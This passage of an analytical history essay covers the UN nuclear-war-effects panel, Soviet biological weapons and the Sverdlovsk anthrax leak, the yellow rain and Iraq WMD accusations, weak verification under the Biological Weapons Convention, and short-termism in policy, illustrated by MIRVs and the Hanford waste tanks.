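The United Nations last studied the effects of nuclear war in the 1980s. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new panel of 21 independent scientists to examine these effects, from radiation to climate, farming and the world economy. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the proposal on 1 November by 144 votes to 3. The full Assembly adopted the resolution, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to the vote record. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour. The United States abstained in the committee and did not vote in December.

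David Riley, Britain's disarmament ambassador, explained his country's objections to the panel in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*. He said that governments had acknowledged the horror of nuclear war since 1968, that plenty of research already existed, and that a panel "could not produce 'new' evidence". He also called the panel's objectives ill-defined and worried about the cost. Diaz-Maurin found no official explanation from France or Russia.

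Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reports that France and Britain tried to persuade other NATO members to vote no. The group, which campaigns for disarmament and lobbied for the resolution, argues that the opponents know how destructive their weapons are and want to keep the public from finding out, but it offers no document to prove this. Riley's argument also has a weakness, because people can know that a nuclear war would be terrible without knowing how many would starve in a country that took no part in it, and the National Academies had just listed important effects that scientists do not understand well. Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence have an obvious interest in leaving such questions unstudied, but a diplomat could also sincerely doubt that another UN report would change anything.

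The panel has to guard against the opposite bias. At its first meeting, in September 2025, it chose Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, as a deputy chair. He told reporters that he hoped to show "through the power of science" that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race (*UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, The Nation (Thailand), 2025). Tomonaga has studied the survivors' illnesses for decades, but he was stating a conclusion about the whole world two years before the report was due. Human extinction is also a much stronger claim than mass starvation. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, thinks that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve most of humanity. That forecast depends heavily on how much of a city burns, a question that war planners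 set aside.

During 2026 the panel mainly gathered evidence and opinions. On 30 April it consulted governments, scientists and campaigners in New York, where participants asked for regular contact with outside experts, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The UN scheduled another session in Geneva for September. In November *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, described the panel's work as still under way. The panel's report is due at the General Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

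## Biological weapons: treaty violation, denial and false accusation

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or keep weapons that spread disease. It has no provision for inspections, which the negotiators of the test ban had argued about for years. Britain's original draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site checks. According to Leitenberg's (2014) statement to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

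Without inspections, governments have to judge each other from ambiguous signs, such as a guarded laboratory or an odd outbreak of disease. Suppose a sign is three times as likely to appear if a country is cheating as if it is not. An analyst who thought the odds of cheating were even should now put the chance at 75 per cent, while one who started at 10 per cent should move only to 25. Both have reasoned correctly, but they will disagree about whether to accuse the country. A government risks accusing an innocent country if it listens to the first analyst, and missing a violation if it listens to the second. Inspectors can narrow the gap by finding stronger evidence. If they found something twenty times as likely under cheating, the first analyst would move from 50 to 95 per cent and the second from 10 to 69.

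The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for two decades, and the United States made two serious accusations on evidence that did not hold up.

### Why the Soviet Union broke the treaty

Soviet leaders were preparing to break the Biological Weapons Convention while they negotiated it. At the end of 1971, about four months before the Soviet Union signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons work, which had begun in 1928. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 sites, many run by Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise.

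The Soviet leaders' reasons are hard to establish because the records of the decision remain secret. The best account comes from interviews with former weapons scientists, most of whom knew little about discussions at the top. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) identifies the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov as one of the two main advocates. He wanted the Soviet Union to catch up in genetics. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the accepted theory of inheritance. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that party leaders would not pay for medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the scientists interviewed agreed that he had persuaded the leadership.

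The other advocate, General Yefim Smirnov, already ran the biological weapons programme and needed to defend it. Some of his colleagues thought that it had achieved little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Western advances in genetics gave him a new argument, that the Americans would use them to make weapons.

Soviet generals also had real security worries. They thought the United States was ahead in nuclear forces, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969. But nobody has found a plan for using the new weapons, and Leitenberg could not establish their intended targets. In slides for a talk at the University of Maryland (2013), he noted that the defence ministry was unenthusiastic about the expansion and suggested that weapons procurement may have been out of control. A large programme without a clear military purpose fits Sagan's domestic explanation better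 than his security one.

Soviet officials justified the programme by saying that the United States was cheating too. The KGB, the Soviet security service, occasionally told weapons scientists this in briefings, but offered no evidence. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. When the Soviet health minister toured its former laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had closed, but may not have told the officials below them. Soviet military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American strength to help generals get money, much as US Air Force intelligence had done with Soviet missiles.

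Some Soviet officials probably believed the charge. In the Soviet Union, an article in a military journal about a possible weapon would have signalled official approval, so they read American speculation the same way. Team B accused American analysts of the same mirror-imaging.

The United States may have encouraged the belief. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee's decision.

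Historians disagree about whether the operation mattered. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in a 2012 book summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, called it "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision. None of the former officials he interviewed had heard of it, and he had found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he had seen. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so its absence from them is weak evidence about 1971. The programme's managers had enough reasons of their own to expand it, and the false reports would at most have helped them argue for expansion.

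Even an official who was misled in 1971 should have had doubts later, because Soviet intelligence searched for the supposed secret American programme for two decades and never found it.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax, a disease that mainly affects livestock. When American diplomats asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals.

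American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, but disagreed about what it proved. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret paper that the department's historians later published, records that most of the agencies thought the laboratory very probably still had an active weapons programme. The State Department's analysts agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks, but saw too little evidence to conclude that production was continuing.

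Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the government on the case in 1980, spent years asking Soviet officials for more information. In 1986 he met doctors in Moscow who had treated the victims, and in April 1988 some of them presented their account to more than 200 American specialists. They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines, and said investigators had found anthrax in meat in patients' refrigerators. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called the account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and in 1927 a batch of sausage had apparently killed 27 people in another Soviet city.

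The American account also had serious mistakes, which made the Soviet one seem more credible. The Defense Intelligence Agency had reported a probable explosion, hundreds of deaths, perhaps more than 1,000 cases and a military takeover of the emergency response. The Soviet doctors' death toll was almost exactly right, although their explanation was false.

Two days after the doctors spoke in Washington, David Einsel, a senior intelligence officer, wrote a secret memo, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), listing facts that their story did not explain. Two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults and no household had more than one case. Families usually share their meat, so this pattern suggested that people had caught the disease at work. Meselson could not respond to the memo because it was secret. He had told American diplomats in Moscow that a plausible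 account was not necessarily a truthful one. His error was honest, but he gave too much weight to evidence that the Soviet government had selected.

### The field study

In June 1992 Meselson was finally able to take a team to the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers worked from an official list of the dead, pathologists' notes, gravestones and interviews with families. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed the interviews, which were meant to find out where each victim had been in the days before falling ill.

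*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped 66 patients by where they had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. The map put 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Infected meat sold at street markets is very unlikely to have produced this pattern.

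Meselson and his colleagues dated the release from five victims who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended military classes inside it. One victim's diary showed that the classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Airport weather records showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, for most of the day, and that it rarely blew that way again that month. They concluded that the laboratory had released a cloud of anthrax on 2 April.

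The researchers found that some victims had fallen ill more than a month after inhaling the anthrax, much later than doctors had thought possible based on the few earlier human cases. Inhaled anthrax could therefore explain why the outbreak lasted six weeks, which had seemed to fit the theory that people were still eating bad meat.

The researchers could not tell what the laboratory had been doing. They estimated that the release was at least 10,000 times smaller than the Defense Intelligence Agency's maximum, so it could have come from research that the convention allows. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, asked why the Soviet government would have lied so elaborately about a mere research accident. But Soviet officials also hid the Kyshtym explosion, which broke no treaty, so the lie is weaker evidence of a violation than his question suggests. Defectors and the Kremlin's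 own papers provide better evidence.

### The Kremlin keeps up the story

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains papers that show how Soviet officials reacted. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before, and the foreign ministry withdrew the idea within a day. The earlier denials had made it harder for later officials to tell the truth.

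On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, took a draft reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured the US secretary of state that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze hinted at the episode and added that "lying is always unproductive".

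Mikhail Gorbachev also denied that the programme existed, although Leitenberg concludes from the Politburo's papers that he knew of it. His officials were also lying to him. The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme's history. Gorbachev was losing control of the country in 1990 and 1991 and depended increasingly on the army and the KGB, which may explain why he never forced an end to the programme. Nearly everyone involved took part in the deception, even if some of them had once believed that the Americans were doing the same.

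In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. That May a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where he had been the regional Communist Party chief at the time. After Vladimir Putin took office, Russia went back to claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

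### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people bleed, vomit and die. Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and a stem from Cambodia on which an American laboratory had found the toxins.

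Samples of the yellow spots were full of pollen. Meselson and several colleagues noticed that the grains were hollow, as if something had digested them, and suggested that the spots were bee droppings. Asian honeybees sometimes leave their nests together and defecate in flight. In 1984 Meselson and Thomas Seeley, an expert on bees, went to Thailand and were caught in a shower of bee droppings. Chinese scientists had already traced a yellow rain in their country to bees in the 1970s. British and US Army laboratories tested many more samples and could not confirm the toxins.

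American officials explained the pollen by suggesting that the Soviets might have mixed it in deliberately. Almost any finding would have fitted their theory, just as it would have fitted the belief that Soviet missiles were hidden in monasteries.

Some researchers still defend the charge. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer examined declassified files in a 2007 article and argued that the refugees' stories were consistent with one another and that other intelligence supported some of them. Defenders also point out that harmless spots on leaves do not rule out an attack, and that the first laboratory reported toxins in the blood and urine of some alleged victims. They are right that bees cannot explain every death. But the refugees were fleeing a war in which many people died of disease and ordinary weapons, and later interviewers found that some witnesses were repeating what others had told them.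 No one has found a munition, and Leitenberg's research on the Soviet programme found no evidence that it made these toxins. The accusation was very probably wrong, but the US government has never withdrawn it.

Wade, a journalist, blamed the administration's "mendacity", but there is little evidence that Haig disbelieved what he said. He had a few alarming samples, sincere witnesses and a rival that was in fact breaking the treaty. The Soviet Union had itself claimed since 1949 that the United States was using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War. Those Korean charges, by contrast, were fraudulent, as Central Committee documents from 1953 explain.

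Suspicion over Sverdlovsk made the second American accusation, about yellow rain, easier to believe in 1981. By 1988 the yellow rain accusation had lost credibility, which led people to doubt the one about Sverdlovsk as well. The newsletter that carried Meselson's article dismissed both as "largely discredited". Meselson and his colleagues had been right about the bees, and this may have made them too ready to think that the government was wrong again.

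### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, written in less than three weeks because Congress was about to vote on going to war. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that its biological programme was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. After the American invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for these weapons and found none. It concluded in its 2004 report that Iraq had apparently destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and abandoned the programme in the mid-1990s.

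The agencies had good reason to be suspicious. Iraq had denied having an offensive biological programme until 1995, when UN inspectors' evidence and then a defector forced it to admit one. Like Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein had encouraged an enemy to overestimate him. He later told an American interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to know how weak he was.

Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball. He claimed to have worked on laboratories hidden in trucks. German intelligence did not let the CIA question him before the war, and some American officials warned that he might be a fabricator. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, nevertheless used the story at the UN in February 2003. In 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made it up.

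The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the evidence or were unsupported by it. It blamed "group think", in which analysts assumed Iraq had weapons and read ambiguous information as evidence of them. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb also concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong". It found that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq had disarmed, and had treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

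Neither inquiry found that officials had forced analysts to change their conclusions. But three Democrats on the Senate committee objected that its report understated the pressure on analysts, and the commission conceded that analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt. The commission had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence. Both inquiries looked mainly for direct pressure, which analysts would have noticed and could report. Indirect politicisation is much harder to detect by asking people whether anyone pressured them.

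In 2008 the Senate committee compared leaders' speeches with the intelligence they had received. It found that their statements about biological weapons generally matched what the agencies had told them, but their suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda did not. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion, but criticised the government for leaving the warnings about weak sources out of its public dossier.

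The biological estimate was therefore mainly an analytic failure, which political leaders had little wish to correct. They had a chance to do so when UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no biological weapons before leaving in March 2003. The inspections could not prove that Iraq had none, but they should have lowered confidence in specific claims. American leaders instead took the lack of findings as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well, so the inspections could not prevent a false accusation.

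### Verification in 2026

Inspections have also been tried in Russia, on a limited scale. In January 1991 British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites, where their hosts lied to them about what they were seeing. The visitors rightly left more suspicious than before. In September 1992 Russia promised to open its military laboratories as well. But its negotiators insisted on settling detailed rules first and demanded access to American military laboratories abroad, and the talks had collapsed by 1996. The three main military sites have remained closed to outsiders.

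The convention's members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and opposed further talks on it. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Leitenberg considers the decision disastrous, because the Soviet case had shown that without verification a country could cheat for 18 years. The argument that inspections would not catch cheats is strong for small laboratories, which could easily disguise their purpose, but weaker for a programme as large as the Soviet one, which had dozens of sites and machines for filling bombs. Inspections would probably have made such a programme much harder to hide, even if they could not have guaranteed that no weapons existed.

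In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to discuss verification again, among other subjects. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but by then it hadn't agreed on a verification system. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. In 2026 the convention still has no inspectors. Members are supposed to declare relevant laboratories and outbreaks each year, but many don't. Nobody checks the declarations, and the Soviet Union filed false ones under Gorbachev.

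A member can also complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Russia used this procedure in 2022, when it alleged that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained. The United States says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

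## Why governments leave slow-building risks to their successors

The lack of inspectors for biological weapons did no visible harm in most years, while providing them would have meant an immediate political fight. Many dangers are likewise small in any one year and troublesome to fix. An official who does nothing about one will probably be out of office before anything goes wrong.

### The arithmetic of a term in office

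Suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster in n years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In this illustration, p is 1 per cent, a disaster would cost 1,000 (in billions of dollars, say), and a reform costing 100 would remove the danger completely.

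| Years counted | Chance of a disaster | Expected saving from the reform | Worth 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 39 | No |
| 8 | 7.7% | 77 | No |
| 11 | 10.5% | 105 | Just |
| 50 | 39.5% | 395 | Yes |
| 100 | 63.4% | 634 | Yes |

A president who counts only the savings from one four-year term would reject the reform, because it would cost 100 and save 39. A president who was sure of serving two terms would reject it too. Each successor inherits the same risk and the same cost, so twelve presidents in a row could refuse for the same reason. By then the country would have run a 38 per cent chance of disaster, even though every president had judged the risk correctly and no year had looked more urgent than the one before.

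The example assumes that presidents get no credit for the reform and do not care what happens after they leave. It also assumes that the reform works at once, its price never changes, a disaster happens only once, and a loss in fifty years matters as much as a loss tomorrow. If the country instead discounts future losses by 3 per cent a year, the saving over fifty years falls from 395 to about 215, which is still more than twice the price. The reform would stop being worthwhile only if the discount rate reached about 9 per cent.

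The size of the risk matters much more. If it is 0.1 per cent a year, the reform would save only 49 over fifty years, and refusing it would be sensible. A president cannot tell from four years in office which figure is right, because four years without a catastrophe are 96 per cent likely if the yearly risk is 1 per cent and 99.6 per cent likely if it is 0.1 per cent.

### What voters reward

Presidents would have a reason to pay for prevention if voters rewarded them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for such rewards in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and nationwide swings between the parties. When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. On average, the party gained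 one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on votes.

Preparedness was a much better investment than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Yet the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and less than $200 million on preparedness. These estimates are averages, and if officials had funded the most urgent projects first, an additional dollar would have prevented less damage. But even a much lower return would have justified spending more.

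Healy and Malhotra doubt that short time horizons, like the president's in the example, explain the result. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes per dollar as relief over the previous three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term. Who received the money mattered more. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending pays for shared benefits, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward it if the money went directly to individuals.

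More recent surveys suggest that voters do want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent said the government should put preventing disasters ahead of relief, and 20 per cent said the opposite. Prevention had majority support even among people who distrusted government. Hearing arguments for relief reduced support for prevention only slightly. The samples were not random, and respondents could favour prevention without having to pay for it. But Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures, which is better evidence that voters want prevention.

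Both studies can be right, because a flood wall that holds is not news, and people who want prevention may never learn which politicians funded it. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If ignorance is the problem, publicity could help more than trying to make voters less selfish about the future. Until voters learn who funded prevention, officials have the same weak incentive to prepare.

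Interest in prevention also fades. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2 per cent called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. After an earlier hurricane, Betsy, in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's flood defences and planned to finish in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008. Eight presidents held office between Betsy and Katrina, which struck in 2005, three years before the work was due to finish.

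Governments do invest in some kinds of prevention. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent heavily on airport security, which passengers see every time they fly. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the country may even have spent too much.

People can also fear a disaster without treating it as a political priority. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, draws on Cold War and more recent surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not name it as one of their country's biggest problems. In 1986 the sociologist Howard Schuman and colleagues found two main reasons. People thought of nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were already hurting them, and they did not believe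 they could do anything about it. A politician with a few years in office has similar reasons to put the problem off.

### Lock-in and the case for deterrence

Putting a decision off can also make it harder. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem in 1980. When a technology is new, people can easily change course, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, armies and careers depend on it, and changing course has become hard. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and the stage at which change has become hard is called lock-in.

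*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* applies the dilemma to nuclear weapons. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading people that something threatens all of humanity and justifies extraordinary measures. In 1945 and 1946 many leading scientists saw the bomb this way, but Truman was only half convinced, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people accepted the danger, alliances and military plans depended on the weapons, as the allies' alarm over Reykjavik showed.

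The article also argues that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far more destructive. The people alive now, and especially their leaders, get most of the benefit. Much of the expected harm falls on other countries and on later generations, and each generation may face the same temptation to keep the weapons. The article suggests that geoengineering and possibly artificial intelligence could become locked in for similar reasons.

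Defenders of deterrence would reply that preventing major wars is an enormous benefit that later generations share. The disagreement depends on both how often wars happen and how many people they kill, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight once every 50 years on average and kill 50 million people each time. With nuclear weapons they would fight once every 300 years and kill 2 billion. The chance of a major war during a four-year term would be 7.8 per cent without the weapons and 1.3 per cent with them, but war would kill an average of 1 million people a year without them and almost 7 million with them.

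On these numbers, a leader who wanted above all to avoid a war while in office would keep the weapons, but one who counted all the expected deaths would give them up, even looking only four years ahead. Short-termism is therefore not enough to explain why governments keep nuclear weapons. They must also care more about how often wars happen than about how bad they are, give less weight to foreigners, or think nuclear war is much less likely than once in 300 years.

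The weapons in this example save lives on balance if nuclear war happens less than once every 2,000 years. Leaders may be right that it does, but the record since 1945 is too short to show this. If major wars still came once every 50 years on average, the chance of eighty years without one would be 20 per cent, so the long peace is some evidence that they have become rarer, whether because of nuclear weapons or for other reasons. But the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war would be 77 per cent if one came every 300 years on average and 96 per cent if one came every 2,000, so the record hardly helps to choose between those two rates. Abolition would also carry risks, since a country might hide some bombs or rush to rebuild them in a crisis.

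### The American lead in MIRVs

A weapon can become hard to give up within two years. In August 1968 the United States began testing MIRVs, which allow one missile to attack several targets, at a time when the Soviet Union had no MIRVs.

MIRVs on land-based missiles give whoever fires first an advantage. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker would need 2,000 missiles to destroy the other side's 1,000. If each carries three, 667 missiles would be enough, and the attacker would have 333 left. Both governments can do this calculation, so in a crisis each would have a reason to fear waiting.

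*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives, describes a 1969 forecast by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles by 1978. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American Minuteman missile. The agency's director, Gerard Smith, who was about to lead the American delegation at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), proposed that both countries forgo MIRVs and missile defences and add no more launchers. Two of Henry Kissinger's White House aides came to support the idea, and Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, briefly supported it too.

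A MIRV ban had to come quickly because it would depend on watching test flights. Satellites and radar could detect test flights but could not count the warheads inside a missile in its silo. In the summer of 1969, Perez told Kissinger in *The Technological Consequences of a MIRV Flight Ban* that if the Soviets developed MIRVs before a ban, the United States could not tell how many they had deployed without "highly intrusive on-site inspections". By that June, the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the following year. Senator Edward Brooke had asked Nixon in April to propose that both countries halt testing immediately, but Kissinger advised against it. Nixon also would not start arms control talks until the Soviets helped to end the Vietnam War. The talks opened in November 1969, and the United States finished its main tests the following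 summer.

*Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), a secret State Department memo written in March 1970, predicted that the United States would pull ahead in the early 1970s but that the advantage would then shift to the Soviet Union. The largest Soviet missile could carry seven times as much as a Minuteman, so by the end of the decade the Soviet Union could have up to 4,600 warheads on its missiles, 3,300 of them able to destroy silos. Spiers recommended keeping open the option of a ban, but admitted that the Soviets might refuse one because only the United States would have a tested weapon.

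Nixon had forbidden Smith's delegation to raise the subject at the first talks or even to explore Soviet views. In April 1970 the White House proposed a ban, but it covered only tests and deployment and required on-site inspections. The Soviets proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests, with no inspections. The American plan would have let the United States keep making a weapon it had nearly finished testing, while the Soviet plan would have let the Soviets catch up. Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress and be refused. Kissinger's memoirs support this. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, quotes a passage in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) in which Kissinger wrote that the offer would give the administration a "positive public posture".

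The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons, signed in May 1972, limited missile launchers for five years but not the warheads on them. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), from the same month, listed as an advantage that the agreement interrupted Soviet programmes and did not restrict American MIRVs. In June, Kissinger assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads "during the period of the agreement", even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. His forecast covered five years, but the weapons would last for decades. The Minuteman III, the first American missile to carry MIRVs, is still in service, although each one now has a single warhead.

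In the spring of 1973, Kissinger warned Nixon in *SALT MIRV Limitations* that unlimited MIRVs "eventually could place us in a disadvantageous position". Nixon agreed to propose that the United States keep its existing 350 land-based missiles with MIRVs and the Soviet Union have none. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, flatly refused. Kissinger later said privately that the American position was so cynical it embarrassed him. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs that summer and deploying them in 1974. In November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed that each country could have 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, a limit that left both programmes plenty of room to grow.

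### Did Kissinger know?

Soon after Ford and Brezhnev met, Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". The documents make it hard to believe that this was an honest error. Kissinger had received the forecast about the SS-9 in June 1969. Krepon reports that on 13 July 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a memo explaining how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American missiles. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* describes what is probably the same memo. An aide thought its forecast so negative that he wondered why the United States would want a SALT agreement. Nixon read it and called it "a very thoughtful paper".

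Kissinger also wrote in 1983 that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. The Soviets did not raise the subject at the first talks, but the American delegation had orders not to ask.

In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Krepon takes the view that Kissinger could have foreseen the consequences of MIRVs and still thought them worth having. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Laird later argued that MIRVs were the only affordable response when Congress was hostile to military spending. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, called the refusal to ban them a "truly fateful decision" that harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have imposed a ban on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to accept it.

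Nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed. Perez thought that even in 1969 it might have been very difficult to convince the Soviets that the United States did not already have MIRVs accurate enough to destroy their silos. The Soviets had reason to worry about American intentions. In August 1972 Brooke reminded Nixon of his written assurance, given less than three years earlier, that the United States had no programme to develop such a weapon (Brooke 1972). Still, the United States would have lost little by making a serious offer in 1969, because it could have resumed testing if the Soviets refused, and it would have learned something about their aims.

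Short-termism explains part of the decision. Nixon and Kissinger gained a lead of a few years and accepted a danger that their own officials expected later in the decade. But they do not seem to have planned to leave the problem to someone else, because it returned while Kissinger was still in office. They also preferred superiority to an agreement, and Nixon took little interest in the details of arms control.

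Soviet MIRVs may have been less dangerous than Americans feared. A Defense Department history calls the new Soviet missiles an emerging "real threat" to Minuteman. But in 2008 Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, used Soviet records to argue that the missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate for a successful first strike. Some American intelligence projections put the number of Soviet warheads on land-based missiles as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, but the actual number was less than half that. The 1969 decision therefore left later presidents with a real Soviet build-up and, once again, an exaggerated fear of it.

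### Hanford's temporary tanks

The harm done by delay is easier to see in a leaking waste tank than in a missile. The Hanford works in Washington state extracted plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel in acid, which left a highly radioactive liquid. From 1944 the operators stored this liquid in underground tanks until there was a permanent solution. To save stainless steel, the builders lined the tanks with ordinary steel, and the operators added alkali to keep the acid from eating through it. The alkali increased the volume of waste and produced a thick sludge that is hard to remove. Engineers expected the tanks to last about 20 to 25 years.

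This was a reasonable choice during the war. The AEC had less excuse for continuing to build single-walled tanks until 1964. In 1948 one of its safety boards had warned that existing disposal methods would cause the gravest problems if they continued for decades. But presidents and generals were asking the AEC for plutonium, and few people outside the site knew about the waste. By the end of the 1950s operators suspected that some tanks were leaking. In 1973 one leaked 115,000 gallons over about seven weeks before managers noticed, although workers had been recording the falling level.

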